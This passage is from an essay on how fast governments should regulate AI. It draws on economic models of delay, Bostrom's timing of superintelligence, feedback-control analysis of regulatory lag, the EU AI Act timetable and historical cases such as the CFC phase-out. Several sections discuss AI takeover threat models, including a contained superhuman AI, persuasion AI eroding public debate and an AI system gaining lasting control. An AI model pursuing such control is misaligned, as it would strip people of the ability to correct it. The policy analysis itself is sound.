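Acemoglu and Lensman, like Arrow and Fisher, assume that knowledge arrives at the same speed however many people use the technology. In *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, Gans (2024) instead assumes that nobody discovers a harm until people use the technology, and that wider use makes discovery more likely.

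Suppose that using a technology fully is worth 1 in each of two periods, but does damage of 4 in each period if the technology is harmful. The second period counts for 90% as much as the first. A planner who will learn nothing should adopt the technology only if the chance of harm is below 25%. If use reveals the harm and the planner can then withdraw the technology, full adoption is worthwhile up to about 39%. Between 25% and 39%, the planner accepts an expected loss in the first period to find out whether the technology is harmful.

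If adoption is irreversible, the planner should adopt fully only when the chance of harm is below about 15%. Between 15% and about 29%, partial adoption is best, because some early use can be worthwhile for what the planner learns from it. Above that, the planner should not adopt. (These thresholds come from re-solving the model, because those printed in the January 2024 manuscript contain algebraic slips.)

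Which assumption is better depends on the harm. AI developers can test in advance whether a system gives useful instructions for making a weapon, but they can learn much less beforehand about how ten years of use will affect schools. A government that delays both uses for the same length of time will probably wait too long for one and learn too little about the other.

Learning by use also requires people to survive the first serious harm. Gans sets aside the most extreme dangers and focuses on harms such as job losses, misinformation and cyberattacks, so his argument for faster adoption doesn't extend to a disaster after which nobody could withdraw the technology.

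### The last chance can come before the disaster

In the example with restraint and capacity, the government knew q. In practice, people may overestimate it because they assume they can act until the harm appears. In *The date of AI Takeover is not the day the AI takes over*, Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who writes about AI, argues that people who want to reduce the risk from AI should plan around the day they can no longer reduce it much, which could be years before AI systems visibly hold power.

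He gives three examples. In the first, a company has built a superhuman AI and keeps it contained, but nobody knows how to make it safe, and rivals who can't be persuaded of the danger will soon release their own. In the second, weaker AI systems have spread through the economy and make so much money that any attempt to slow their development meets overwhelming political opposition. In the third, AI is good at little except persuasion, but it has made public debate so tribal that governments no longer listen to warnings.

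A commenter on the essay objected that a point of no return exists only relative to a particular way of intervening, and gave the example of a ball dropped from 20 metres, which lands after about two seconds. A net that can hold a ball moving at 10 metres a second has to catch it within the first second, but a net that can handle twice that speed can catch it just above the ground, so nobody can say when it becomes too late to stop the ball without knowing which net will be used.

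Kokotajlo agreed, and said he meant the point at which a particular group loses most of its current influence. He also allows that this influence may decline gradually over several years, which makes his concept closer to the closing of a window than to a point of no return in the strict sense. In his example of AI spreading through the economy, a government could still restrict the systems if enough voters demanded it. This is lock-in, and calling it a point of no return could persuade people to give up while they still have a chance.

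His practical advice still holds despite the objection. Anyone planning to act should take the last moment at which the action would help and subtract the time it takes to have an effect. A safety rule that takes three years to pass and enforce has to start at least three years before the systems it is meant to control become uncontrollable. A company that can change its own product in a week has a much later deadline.

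Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen (2025), in *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance*, give a more general reason to expect early deadlines. A *complex system*, such as a financial market or power grid, has many parts that interact so strongly that the behaviour of the whole is hard to predict. Small failures in such systems can cascade, as when a power cut takes down the internet connections that the grid relies on. Kolt and colleagues think AI is similar, since a flaw in one widely used model can appear in every product built on it.

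They argue that in such systems the case for strong intervention may weaken over time, even though the evidence improves. They compare AI with a pandemic, in which closing borders works far better before the disease has spread. If there are 100 cases today and the number doubles every three days, there will be about 1,000 in ten days. A health service that can trace the contacts of at most 1,000 people therefore has ten days to act, and spending a week collecting better data would use up most of that time.

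The comparison shows what can happen when harm grows exponentially, but it doesn't establish that a particular AI system will cause such harm. Many complex systems absorb shocks without a cascade. And if nobody can predict how a complex system will develop, it is also hard to predict how it will respond to an early intervention.

### Can people undo early action?

That difficulty bears on the claim that early action is reversible. The act, wait or capacity example assumed that restraint costs 10 whatever happens. Suppose instead that the government can lift the restraint and recover part of that cost once it learns that the technology is harmless. If it recovers more than 2, restraint has a lower expected cost than the capacity plan's 8.4. But if the restraint proves permanent and forfeits a further 10 in benefits when the technology is harmless, its expected cost rises to 18, which is worse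 than even waiting with q = 0.3.

AI policy includes both rules that are easy to reverse and rules that are hard to change. Kolt and colleagues note that in January 2025 President Trump revoked his predecessor's October 2023 executive order on AI. They expect the EU's AI Act to be difficult to amend, although it provides ways to change some key provisions, such as the list of high-risk uses. They also find it unclear what information would lead the EU to add a use to that list or remove one. An executive order is easy to undo, but because the next president can cancel it, it offers little protection against a harm that takes ten years to develop.

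Repealing a rule may not undo its effects. *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm* (Paz, 2025) argues that companies respond to regulation by redesigning products to fit its categories, or by moving risky work to places with less supervision. Some of these effects appear long after the rule comes into force, and small corrections may not reverse them. Paz offers no data, so his paper gives a reason to look for such effects in a particular case but doesn't show how common they are.

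Governments therefore have to design and pay for reversibility. A pause is easy to lift if it covers one type of experiment and laboratories keep their staff and equipment, but not once the researchers have found other careers, even if the law itself is simple to repeal.

### What does delay cost?

The philosopher Nick Bostrom measures the losses from restraint in lives, rather than in money or output, the measures used so far. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) asks when people should launch an AI far more capable than any human, given that it might kill everyone but might also cure ageing and disease. He compares the decision to a patient's choice about whether to have dangerous surgery for a condition that will otherwise be fatal. He rejects the popular comparison with Russian roulette because a person who declines to play is safe, whereas about 170,000 people die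 every day without superintelligence.

His simplest model assumes that people alive today have 40 years left on average. If superintelligence gave everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, they could expect about 1,400 years. Launching it immediately, compared with never launching it, would lengthen the average life as long as the chance of extinction, x, satisfies

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which means any x below about 97%. If success added only 20 years, the limit would be 33%.

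Most people would prefer to launch later and more safely. Bostrom therefore lets the risk fall each year as safety research advances, while people continue to die of other causes. The best delay is

t* = (1/r) ln[p₀(m₀ + r)/(m₀ − m₁)]

where p₀ is the risk of extinction today and r is the continuous rate at which it falls. The yearly death rates before and after a successful launch are m₀ = 1/40 and m₁ = 1/1,400. If the expression in square brackets is 1 or less, the best delay is zero. The table applies the formula to a few cases.

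| Yearly fall in risk | Best delay if risk starts at 20% | Best delay if risk starts at 50% | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | None | 20% or 50% |
| 10% | 8 months | 9.4 years | 19% |
| 50% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 3% |
| 90% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1% |

Long delays make sense only when the risk is high and safety research progresses at a moderate speed, because very fast research is soon finished and waiting for very slow research achieves little. The last column shows that when the risk falls by 10% a year, the model's best policy is to launch while there is still a 19% chance of killing everyone.

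This follows from what Bostrom calls a *person-affecting* perspective, which counts only the interests of people who already exist. He explicitly leaves future generations to later work. Including them can make the best delay much longer. Suppose that extinction would also prevent ten future lives of 1,400 years each for every person alive today, and that delay alone doesn't endanger those lives. With an initial risk of 20% that falls by 10% a year, the best delay rises from 8 months to about 28 years, and the risk at launch falls to about 1%.

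Bostrom also considers changes that leave out future people. Giving less weight to distant years usually lengthens the delay, because it shrinks the benefit of a very long life. Risk aversion usually lengthens it too, since few people would accept a coin toss between doubling their remaining years and dying at once. Giving priority to people who are old, sick or poor shortens it, because they have less to lose and less time to wait.

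In a more detailed model, he separates the time before the technology is ready from a deliberate pause afterwards. He expects safety research to speed up sharply once researchers can study the actual system, then slow as they solve the easier problems. The best pause in this model is often a few months or years, with the launch depending on test results rather than a fixed date. He summarises the strategy as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". Developers would move quickly until they have the capability, then slow down before using it widely.

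Bostrom doesn't treat this as a recommendation, partly because a badly run pause could do more harm than good. If it comes too early, people may conclude that it was pointless and refuse another when they need one. It may push research into secret military programmes or less careful countries. Computing hardware may keep improving during the pause and cause a sudden jump when it ends. A temporary pause could also become a permanent ban. He offers these as possibilities, without estimating how likely they are.

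*Full speed ahead!* is an angry reply by the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström, who counts Bostrom among the main influences on his thinking about AI. He objects to leaving out future generations and doubts that the model describes what living people want. He thinks most people would be appalled by an offer of a thousand years of life in exchange for even a 1% chance that AI kills everyone. He wants at least a solid majority of the world's population to consent before anyone takes that risk, and notes that Bostrom never mentions consent. He also fears that policymakers will read the calculations as advice, despite the paper's stated limits.

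The surgery comparison is especially awkward on the question of consent, since a surgeon normally asks the patient. Bostrom is still right that delay leads to deaths, and anyone who proposes a long halt should count them. But for people who care about what happens after they die, his calculation can't show that those deaths are reason enough to reject a halt.

Bostrom's strategy also depends on somebody being able to stop at the last moment. In the earlier example, this means assuming that q is high, but Kokotajlo describes cases in which rivals or political opponents prevent a pause. Bostrom himself observes that any AI developer's lead over the others is only a few months. A developer that paused alone would lose its lead within that time, so a pause lasting years would need an agreement among rivals or governments, and they would have to start negotiating it well before the pause was needed.

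## What does steering a fast-moving technology require?

An agreement that rivals negotiate years before they need it will probably be partly wrong by the time they use it, because the technology will have changed. They will need some way to notice the change and adjust, which engineers call *feedback control*. A thermostat, for example, measures a room's temperature, switches the heating on or off depending on how far the reading is from the chosen temperature, and then measures again. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) applies the same idea to the companies that build the most advanced AI. It adds that information has to arrive while there is still time to change course, a condition that governments, unlike thermostats, often fail to meet.

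### Load, lag, gain and lead

In *The Nerves of Government* (1963), the political scientist Karl Deutsch based a theory of government on feedback. He noted that the word "government" comes from a Greek root for the steersman's art. A steersman watches how the ship responded to the last turn before deciding on the next one, and Deutsch thought governments pursue their goals in much the same way. He named four quantities that determine whether they succeed, in a passage quoted in Powell's *An Analysis of Congressional Process* (1985).

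| Quantity | Deutsch's meaning | Governance function | Example for AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Load | How far and how fast the target moves | Monitoring, which measures the load | Counting which firms use a new system, and for what |
| Lag | Time between receiving information and acting on it | Speed of rule-making | Months needed to amend a testing rule |
| Gain | How much behaviour changes with each correction | Strength of response | Size of a fine, or breadth of a restriction |
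| Lead | How far ahead of the latest information people can accurately predict | Forecasting | Estimating what next year's models will do |

A government is more likely to succeed if load and lag are small and lead is large. More gain helps up to a point, then makes things worse. Deutsch counts only accurate predictions as lead, so his claim that lead always helps is true almost by definition. A confident but wrong forecast could be worse than no forecast.

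Deutsch's lag starts when information arrives, but his questions for governments also cover the time officials take to notice a problem. Officials then have to decide, consult people and send out orders, and everyone affected has to change old habits. He also thought a government's capacity to learn depends on how many of its resources are uncommitted. A regulator whose inspectors all have full caseloads can't do much about a surprise, however early the warning, so learning to steer requires some spare staff.

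### Correcting an error that is out of date

A person in an unfamiliar shower turns the tap, feels no change, turns it further, and a few seconds later finds the water scalding. A government that acts on old information can make the same mistake. Let e(t) be the gap between a technology's trajectory and the one people want, and suppose that in each period the government corrects a share g of the gap it observed d periods earlier:

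e(t+1) = e(t) − g·e(t − d)

Matsunaga (1999), in *The asymptotic stability of x_{n+1}-x_{n}+Ax_{n-k}=0*, states the exact condition under which the error dies away, which earlier mathematicians had proved:

0 < g < 2 cos(dπ/(2d + 1))

The upper limit is 2 with no delay, 1 with a delay of one period and 0.62 with a delay of two. A regulator who revises a rule every year using two-year-old figures should therefore correct less than 62% of the error measured in those figures. The next table shows what happens with a delay of one period.

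| Share corrected (g) | Error in periods 0 to 7 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1, 1, 0.75, 0.50, 0.31, 0.19, 0.11, 0.06 | Settles without overshooting |
| 0.5 | 1, 1, 0.50, 0, −0.25, −0.25, −0.13, 0 | Overshoots a little, then settles |
| 1 | 1, 1, 0, −1, −1, 0, 1, 1 | Repeats for ever |
| 1.2 | 1, 1, −0.20, −1.40, −1.16, 0.52, 1.91, 1.29 | Swings more and more widely |

When g = 1, the government removes the whole error in period 2, but its latest figures still show the error from period 1, so it corrects the same error a second time. Keeping a record of corrections that haven't yet shown up in the figures would prevent this, and it requires no knowledge of the future.

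If the technology keeps moving, gentler corrections leave a larger lasting error. Suppose it moves one unit further from what people want in every period. The error then settles at 1/g, where g is the share of the observed error that the government corrects each period. That is 2 if the government corrects half of the error and 4 if it corrects a quarter. When information arrives late, the government must therefore choose between strong corrections that risk overshooting and gentle ones that trail behind. A forecast can ease that choice by letting the government offset some of the movement in advance. If it can predict and offset three-quarters of each period's movement, the error at g = 0.25 falls from 4 to 1.

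Another mistake is to try to make up for past neglect. American Scientist's *Everything Is Under Control* describes a cruise control that can't hold 60 miles an hour uphill and compensates by going 80 on the other side. Engineers prevent such swings by making the controller also respond to how fast the error is changing, so it eases off as the error shrinks. Legislators who have ignored a problem for ten years might do well to check whether it is already shrinking before they pass the harshest law available.

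The equation assumes that every overshoot can be reversed and that the error does no lasting damage while it persists. When either assumption fails, as in a pandemic, slow and gentle correction can be the worst choice.

### The timetable of the EU AI Act

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021. ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, during the negotiations, and legislators added duties for developers of general-purpose models, which the proposal had not covered. The EU adopted the law in spring 2024, according to Smuha's *Introductory Note to Regulation 2024/1689*. It entered into force that August, but most of its duties were to start later.

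An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, changed the timetable in July 2026. The table uses the new dates from *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, published by the Slovenian regulator AKOS.

| Stage | Date | Months since proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Act enters into force | August 2024 | 39 |
| First bans apply | February 2025 | 45 |
| Duties for general-purpose models apply | August 2025 | 51 |
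| Omnibus enters into force | July 2026 | 63 |
| Duties for stand-alone high-risk systems apply (originally August 2026) | December 2027 | 79 |
| Duties for high-risk systems inside products apply (originally August 2027) | August 2028 | 87 |

Developers of stand-alone high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, have to comply after a lag of 79 months. Of these, 39 passed before the Act was in force, 24 were planned preparation, and 16 are delay. More than half of the lag therefore comes after the legislature had passed the Act.

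According to the amending law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), delays in preparing technical standards and setting up national authorities made compliance more burdensome than expected. The Commission also missed the February 2026 deadline for guidance on which systems count as high-risk, and several member states had not yet named an enforcement body, according to Digital Watch's *Commission delays high risk AI guidance*. Based on the dates in Garrigues' *The AI Digital Omnibus Regulation has been published*, the amendment took effect only six days before the high-risk duties would have begun.

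The Commission's proposal of November 2025 would have started the duties for high-risk AI systems once the standards were ready, with final deadlines in case the standards were late. Leaseurope's *New application dates high risk AI system rules* reports that legislators chose fixed dates instead. A fixed date may arrive before companies know how to comply, as nearly happened in August 2026. But if the duties wait for the standards, companies that help write the standards have a reason to work slowly.

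The delay covered only part of the law. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force* notes that the existing bans and duties for general-purpose models stayed in place. The Omnibus also banned AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent, and Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that it gave the Commission's AI Office a larger enforcement role. The Omnibus took about eight months from proposal to law, compared with 39 for the original Act, so the EU can amend its AI rules faster than it first made them.

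Each EU member state originally had until August 2026 to set up one of the Act's regulatory sandboxes for supervised testing. The deadline is now August 2027, according to FPF's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026), so officials will have up to a year less to learn from these trials before the high-risk duties begin.

### How far does AI move in that time?

METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, has the best-known measure of their progress. It times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and estimates the length of the tasks, in human working time, that a model can complete with a 50% success rate. This length doubled about every seven months for models released between 2019 and 2025. The UK AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026) gives a doubling time of about four months for a stricter version that requires an 80% success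 rate.

The AI Act allowed 24 months to prepare for most high-risk duties. In that time, a quantity that doubles every four months grows 64-fold, and one that doubles every seven months grows about 11-fold. The 16-month delay multiplies the first by a further 16 and the second by about five, if the trends last that long.

These figures are less reliable than they look. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) found a doubling time of 89 days for models since 2024, which would mean nearly 300-fold growth in 24 months. Two months later METR corrected its method, which lowered the values for some recent models by up to 20%. METR also considers results above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, and the best models have reached that level, so the measure is least reliable for the models that regulators most want to know about. Success half the time on well-defined tasks is also weak evidence of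 whether a company could safely leave a model in charge of its accounts.

Harm doesn't increase in direct proportion to the length of task an AI system can complete. A hiring tool doesn't become 64 times as discriminatory because its model can work for 64 times as long. Even if AI systems change faster than people can respond, as *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out, the gap between capability and control need not widen, because existing restrictions may already cover a change and developers can postpone a release until a response is ready.

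Regulators also need to know where people use AI, which capability tests don't measure. *The Biggest Risk of Embodied AI is Governance Lag* (2026) warns that robots running on general-purpose models may reorganise the tasks within a job without changing the job statistics. According to the paper, there is little direct evidence yet about how widely companies use these robots. The paper proposes common reporting on deployment and indicators of the governance lag, so officials could see whether they are catching up.

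### Do the tools for adjusting rules work?

Governments and companies have several ways to shorten lag or gain some lead. AI-specific evidence is scarce, so most of the evidence below comes from older fields.

**Incident reporting** lets regulators learn of failures they would otherwise discover late or never. The AI Act already requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents. But people are reluctant to report their own mistakes. In 2007 Sari, Sheldon and colleagues compared a British hospital's incident reports with the notes on about 1,000 admissions. Together they revealed 324 safety incidents, of which staff had reported only 54. Incidents had harmed patients in 110 admissions, and the reporting system had picked up six of these. A regulator relying on those reports would have thought the hospital far safer than it was.

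American aviation deals with this reluctance by having NASA, which can't punish anyone, collect confidential reports. Crew who report an unintentional violation promptly can usually avoid a penalty. The scheme has received well over a million reports since 1976, but it is hard to say how much of aviation's improved safety is due to it.

**Triggered commitments** specify in advance what a developer or government will do if a measurement crosses a threshold. They save time because people argue about the response before the result comes in, when nobody yet knows whose product will be affected. In May 2025 Anthropic applied stricter security and misuse protections to its model Claude Opus 4 because it couldn't rule out that the model had crossed one of the company's thresholds. So a voluntary trigger can change what a company does, but it is much less certain that one can hold a company to something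 expensive. Semafor reported that in February 2026 Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development whenever its safeguards were inadequate, and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

A trigger written into law is harder to abandon but can become outdated. The AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Computation is easier to measure than danger, but engineers keep finding ways to get the same abilities with less of it, so a fixed threshold will miss a growing number of capable models.

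**Delegated rule-making** lets an agency update such details without a new law. *Chapter XI* of the AI Act gives the Commission the power, for five years from August 2024, to change the computing threshold, among other things. *Article 97, EU AI Act* gives the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, three months to object, or six if either asks for more time. That is much faster than 39 months, although it excludes the time the Commission takes to write the change.

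An agency can still be slow to act after lawmakers delegate power to it. The US Government Accountability Office reported in 2012 that the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) had taken more than seven years on average to issue a workplace safety standard, and in one case 19 years. Congress had given OSHA the power to set standards, but the agency still had to complete many procedural steps and prepare for challenges in court.

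**Review clauses** require officials to reconsider a rule at set times. According to the European Commission's *Article 112* page, the Commission must check the lists of banned practices and high-risk uses once a year, and report on broader questions by August 2028 and every four years after that. A quantity that doubles every four months would grow about 4,000-fold between one report and the next.

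Officials also miss review deadlines. Since 1977 American law has required the Environmental Protection Agency to review its air quality standards every five years. The agency set a limit for lead in 1978 and didn't change it until 2008, when it cut the limit to a tenth of the old level after campaigners had sued. The legal deadline didn't produce timely reviews, but it did strengthen the campaigners' case.

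**Sunset clauses** end a rule on a set date unless legislators renew it. Sixteen surveillance powers in the American Patriot Act of 2001 were due to expire in 2005, and Congress made fourteen of them permanent in 2006. A ban on some semi-automatic weapons expired in 2004 because Congress did not renew it. A sunset clause means a rule's supporters must win a vote to keep it, but it doesn't produce evidence of whether the rule works. It will therefore help most if the same law pays for a study that finishes before the expiry date.

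### Do policymakers know enough to steer?

A fast, well-staffed regulator could still steer in the wrong direction. EIG doubts that governments can know which direction is right. Its main example is *so-so automation*, technology that replaces workers without raising productivity enough to create demand for labour elsewhere, with self-checkout machines a common example. To discourage such technology, officials would have to predict whether workers will use a given AI tool as an aid or lose their tasks to it, and how it will affect productivity and hiring at other firms. They would also need to guess which later inventions will depend on it. Even the laser's inventor, Theodore Maiman, called it "a solution seeking a problem" several years after he built it.

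Automatic telephone switching put many American operators out of work. Years later these women were less likely to be working, and those who found new jobs tended to earn less. But younger women who entered the labour market afterwards suffered no lasting harm, and automatic switching led to the digital switches behind modern telecommunications. EIG concludes that governments should leave the technology alone and help the people it displaces, using policies that would be worthwhile whether or not AI disrupts the labour market.

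The feedback model helps show how much a government needs to know to steer a technology. With a delay of one period, any g between 0 and 1 eventually removes the error, so a government can badly misjudge the strength of its response and still succeed. But it has to get the direction right, because if g is negative, each "correction" makes the error larger. EIG's objection is strongest where experts disagree about direction, as they do about the effect of many AI tools on employment. It is much weaker where almost everyone agrees, for instance that a public chatbot shouldn't help people make nerve gas.

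Paz instead proposes treating each rule as an intervention whose effects nobody fully knows. Officials would first test it in a simulation, then observe its effects in practice and revise it. Simulations can reveal unforeseen side effects, but they depend on assumptions about how companies will react. Companies may also move risky work to places with less supervision, so an agency that monitors only the activities it regulates could conclude that a rule has worked when it has only moved the problem.

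EIG also worries about *regulatory capture*, in which the largest companies use their expertise to shape rules that keep out competitors. Steering makes this danger worse in one respect, since each adjustment gives lobbyists another chance to influence the rules. *Who Can Say No?* suggests that outsiders look for observable evidence that overseers have used their authority, including a case in which they stopped something, rather than accept the existence of a committee as proof of control.

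A government that declines to steer a technology still influences it. EIG acknowledges that federal support was pivotal for the early internet, GPS and mRNA vaccines, but argues that the officials who award research grants don't have to predict effects on employment. They don't, but the grants have those effects anyway. A government that buys AI systems, funds computing centres and trains engineers is already changing how AI develops, and it won't know how unless it measures the results.

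### What if somebody steers very well?

Owen Cotton-Barratt and Raymond Douglas ask what it would take to steer not just one technology but the long-run course of history. In their Strange Cities essay they set out three conditions for a sufficiently powerful person, organisation or coalition:

- It has enough foresight to understand and shape new forces as they emerge.
- It cares significantly about long-term consequences.
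- It can coordinate well enough to carry out what it thinks would be good.

In Deutsch's terms, foresight provides lead, coordination affects both lag and gain, and concern for the long term sets the goal the system pursues. Cotton-Barratt and Douglas think the world falls far short on all three. People have made large attempts to steer before, such as framing the US constitution, abolishing slavery and founding the United Nations. Some succeeded to a significant degree, but all had important unforeseen consequences.

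AI could help with the first and third conditions. Better forecasts would show people more of the consequences of their choices. AI assistants could negotiate thousands of agreements that people don't have time to discuss, and AI inspectors could check that a rival is keeping a promise without revealing the rival's secrets. But AI could also make competition so intense that organisations lose their influence if they pursue anything except efficiency and growth. One reader of the essay doubted that anybody could keep control permanently, because that would require restraining every form of competition, including competition inside the group that steers.

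A group that met all three conditions could prevent the rise of any force it disliked, including one that might replace it. Cotton-Barratt and Douglas call the shift to a world with such a group the *Choice Transition*. They think it would probably never be reversed and could go very well or very badly, depending on who steers and what they value. A well-informed democracy might meet the conditions, but so might a single state, an immortal dictator or an AI system. Mass automation could make the worse outcomes more likely, because rulers who no longer need people's labour have less reason to share power with them. Cotton-Barratt and Douglas hope a broad coalition will learn to steer before any single group can seize control, although they doubt this is feasible today.

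A milder form of the problem affects ordinary regulation. An official who wants to shorten the lag will be tempted to cut consultation, which is slow but, as Collingridge saw, helps to catch mistakes. Consultation also lets people say that the government is pursuing the wrong goal. The Commission's delegated powers under the AI Act are a compromise. The Commission can change a threshold within months, but either the Parliament or the Council can block the change or revoke the power.

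## Can a technology be redirected, and when is that better than steering?

Redirecting a technology often means giving it up while rivals still want it, and some social scientists doubt that such restraint can last.

### Competition and choice

*Technological determinism* is a family of claims that technology develops by its own logic and shapes society more than society shapes it. Historians who study inventions closely tend to reject the idea because they find only people making decisions in the records. Allan Dafoe, a political scientist who directs frontier safety and governance at Google DeepMind, thinks they miss a pattern that appears only over long periods. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, he says that any community can ignore a new technology for a while, but if another community adopts it and becomes richer or better armed, the first must eventually adopt it too or lose resources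 to the second.

Dafoe's main example is Japan under the Tokugawa shoguns, who put gunmakers under central control and paid them not to make guns. Villagers kept many guns for hunting and for scaring animals off their crops, so Dafoe goes too far when he says the technology was forgotten, but Japan did fall far behind Western armies. In 1853 the American commodore Matthew Perry arrived with steamships and cannon to demand trade, and promised to come back with more. Within fifteen years the shogunate had fallen, and its successors began copying Western industry.

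The restraint lasted roughly two centuries, largely because Japan is an island and its rivals were slow to arrive. A faster technology would allow much less time. If adopters grow 1% a year faster than a country that refuses, they are about 10% larger after ten years, compared with about six times as large if they grow 20% a year faster.

Dafoe also suspects that most claims of path dependence are overstated, because the technology that won was usually the more practical one. *Are Technologies Inevitable*, an essay by the economist Matt Clancy, finds that small-scale "replays" of technological history show at least noticeable path dependence, but allows that only a few of the many possible technologies may be useful. Redirecting is much easier if a second path is nearly as good as the first. Claims that no such path exists deserve some suspicion when they come from people who profit from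 the current one. Stirling argues in *Responsibility and the hidden politics of directionality* that powerful interests routinely present the innovations they favour as inevitable.

Competition also depends on rules. A company that gives up a cheap chemical alone loses customers to companies that still sell it, but if every company has to give it up at once, customers go to whichever company sells the best replacement. Dafoe's argument is therefore a good reason to expect restraint by one competitor to fail, but a weaker reason to expect an agreement covering all the main competitors to fail.

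### Five attempts to stop or replace a technology

The table compares five cases. Chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, are gases that manufacturers used in refrigerators and spray cans. Mirror-image bacteria would be built from molecules that mirror natural ones, as a left glove mirrors a right one.

| Case | Entrenchment at the time | Actors | Substitute | Verification | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
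| CFCs, from 1987 | High, after some fifty years of use | Few producers | Known, but mostly not yet on sale | Production and trade reports, air samples | Nearly all use ended |
| Recombinant DNA, 1974 to 1976 | Very low | A limited number of laboratories, mostly on public grants | Safer versions of the same experiments | Grant conditions and local committees | Short pause, then growth under rules |
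| Human reproductive cloning, from 1997 | None | Potentially many clinics | Other fertility treatment | Poor before a birth, good after it | No confirmed birth |
| Civil nuclear power, from the 1970s | High | Few electricity companies in each country | Coal and gas, later wind and solar | Easy, because plants are large | Stopped in some countries, growing in others |
| Mirror-image bacteria, from 2024 | None, since nobody has made one | Few capable laboratories | Making mirror molecules chemically | Difficult | Too early to judge |

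### The CFC treaty

The phase-out of CFCs is probably the best example of people redirecting an established technology worldwide. In 1974 two chemists warned that CFCs could destroy the ozone layer, which protects living things from ultraviolet light. Governments signed the Montreal Protocol in 1987, two years after British scientists reported a hole in the layer over Antarctica. *A critical review of the successful CFC phase-out versus the delayed methyl bromide phase-out* (Gareau, 2010) puts the resulting reduction in CFC use at almost 95%.

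The CFC market was unusually easy to change. According to GESDA's *We Solved the Ozone Hole Problem 40 Years Ago*, a few companies made nearly all CFCs, and the American firm DuPont made a quarter of the world's supply, so the industry could follow once DuPont accepted a phase-out. GESDA also says that substitutes were "close at hand", which is true of the chemistry. The environmental news site Dialogue Earth recounts that DuPont identified HFC-134a as a replacement in 1976 and patented a way to make it in 1980. But the company then cut back its research on substitutes, because they would have cost more than CFCs and new regulation looked unlikely.

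Dugoua (2021) measured the treaty's effect on invention by counting patents that mentioned CFC substitutes and comparing them with patents on molecules that had similar industrial uses but no connection with ozone. Before 1987 there were few patents on substitutes and the number wasn't rising. Afterwards it rose by about 400% relative to the comparison group, or nearer 135% using a different statistical method, so the exact size of the increase is uncertain. On either estimate, most of the inventing came after governments had committed themselves, so a government that waited for finished substitutes before acting might have waited a long time.

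DuPont changed its mind partly for commercial reasons. CFCs were becoming less profitable, and Maxwell and Briscoe (1997), in *There's Money in the Air*, argue that international regulation offered DuPont and a few other producers a more profitable market for new chemicals. Falkner (2005), in *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection*, describes how leading chemical firms at first opposed a binding agreement and later helped make it work. Gareau calls the treaty a "best-case scenario" for CFC producers. The treaty is therefore poor evidence that governments can redirect an industry when its largest firms are determined to resist.

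Scale is another reason for caution. In *We Need Political Not Technological Innovation*, the political theorist Alyssa Battistoni compares CFC production worth $2.2 billion in 1987 with oil and gas revenue of $2.5 trillion in 2019. Even after adjusting for inflation, the oil and gas figure is about 500 times the CFC figure.

The treaty also included a good deal of steering. The 1987 version required rich countries only to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the century. As the science and the substitutes improved, governments agreed in 1990 to end production and in 1992 to end it sooner. Victor and Sabel (2022), in *Fixing the Climate*, treat the protocol as a success of *experimentalist* governance, in which officials and companies try out solutions and share what they learn. In their account, as summarised in Foreword Reviews' *Fixing the Climate*, standards were strict but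 flexible, and a company that lagged behind faced harsher rules and the loss of its market.

Governments have also had to correct their choice of replacement. C2ES, an American climate policy organisation, describes the shift from CFCs to HCFCs, which damage ozone less, and then to HFCs, which don't contain the chlorine that does the damage. Many HFCs are powerful greenhouse gases, and in 2016 governments agreed to phase those down as well. That would have been harder if the 1987 treaty had named HFCs as the permanent replacement.

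Cheating has done limited damage so far. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned gas, CFC-11, had been rising for several years, and air samples pointed to eastern China as a main source. Emissions fell after the discovery. The ozone layer could tolerate a few years of illegal production because the damage depends on the total amount of gas, and the rest of the world had already stopped making it.

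### Stopping before there is an industry

In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues asked scientists everywhere to postpone certain experiments with recombinant DNA. About 140 people met at Asilomar in California the following February and agreed that most of the work could resume, with stricter precautions for more dangerous experiments. Some experiments had to use bacteria too weak to survive outside the laboratory. The US National Institutes of Health turned these ideas into rules for its grant holders in 1976 and relaxed the rules as evidence of safety accumulated. By 1982 a company was selling human insulin made by modified bacteria.

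Asilomar was an example of steering, though it is often cited as one of redirection. The scientists paused some experiments until they had agreed on safeguards, and their technology went on to become an industry. The episode shows that a small profession can stop briefly when its members largely agree and depend on the same funders. It gives little evidence of whether the scientists would have stopped for good, or whether companies would have joined them after investing heavily.

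Human reproductive cloning looks more like lasting restraint. Many countries banned it after scientists announced in 1997 that they had cloned Dolly the sheep. The United States never passed a federal ban, yet nobody there or elsewhere has produced a confirmed human clone. But Dolly was the only lamb born from 277 reconstructed embryos, and most people who want a child have safer and more popular options. It is hard to tell how much of the restraint comes from law and moral disgust, and how much from the lack of a good reason to clone a person.

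A related case suggests that disgust alone isn't enough to stop people from using a technology. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited when they were embryos, despite wide agreement among scientists that it was too early to try. A Chinese court sent him to prison. He believed the editing was useful because it could protect against HIV, and he needed only a small team to do it.

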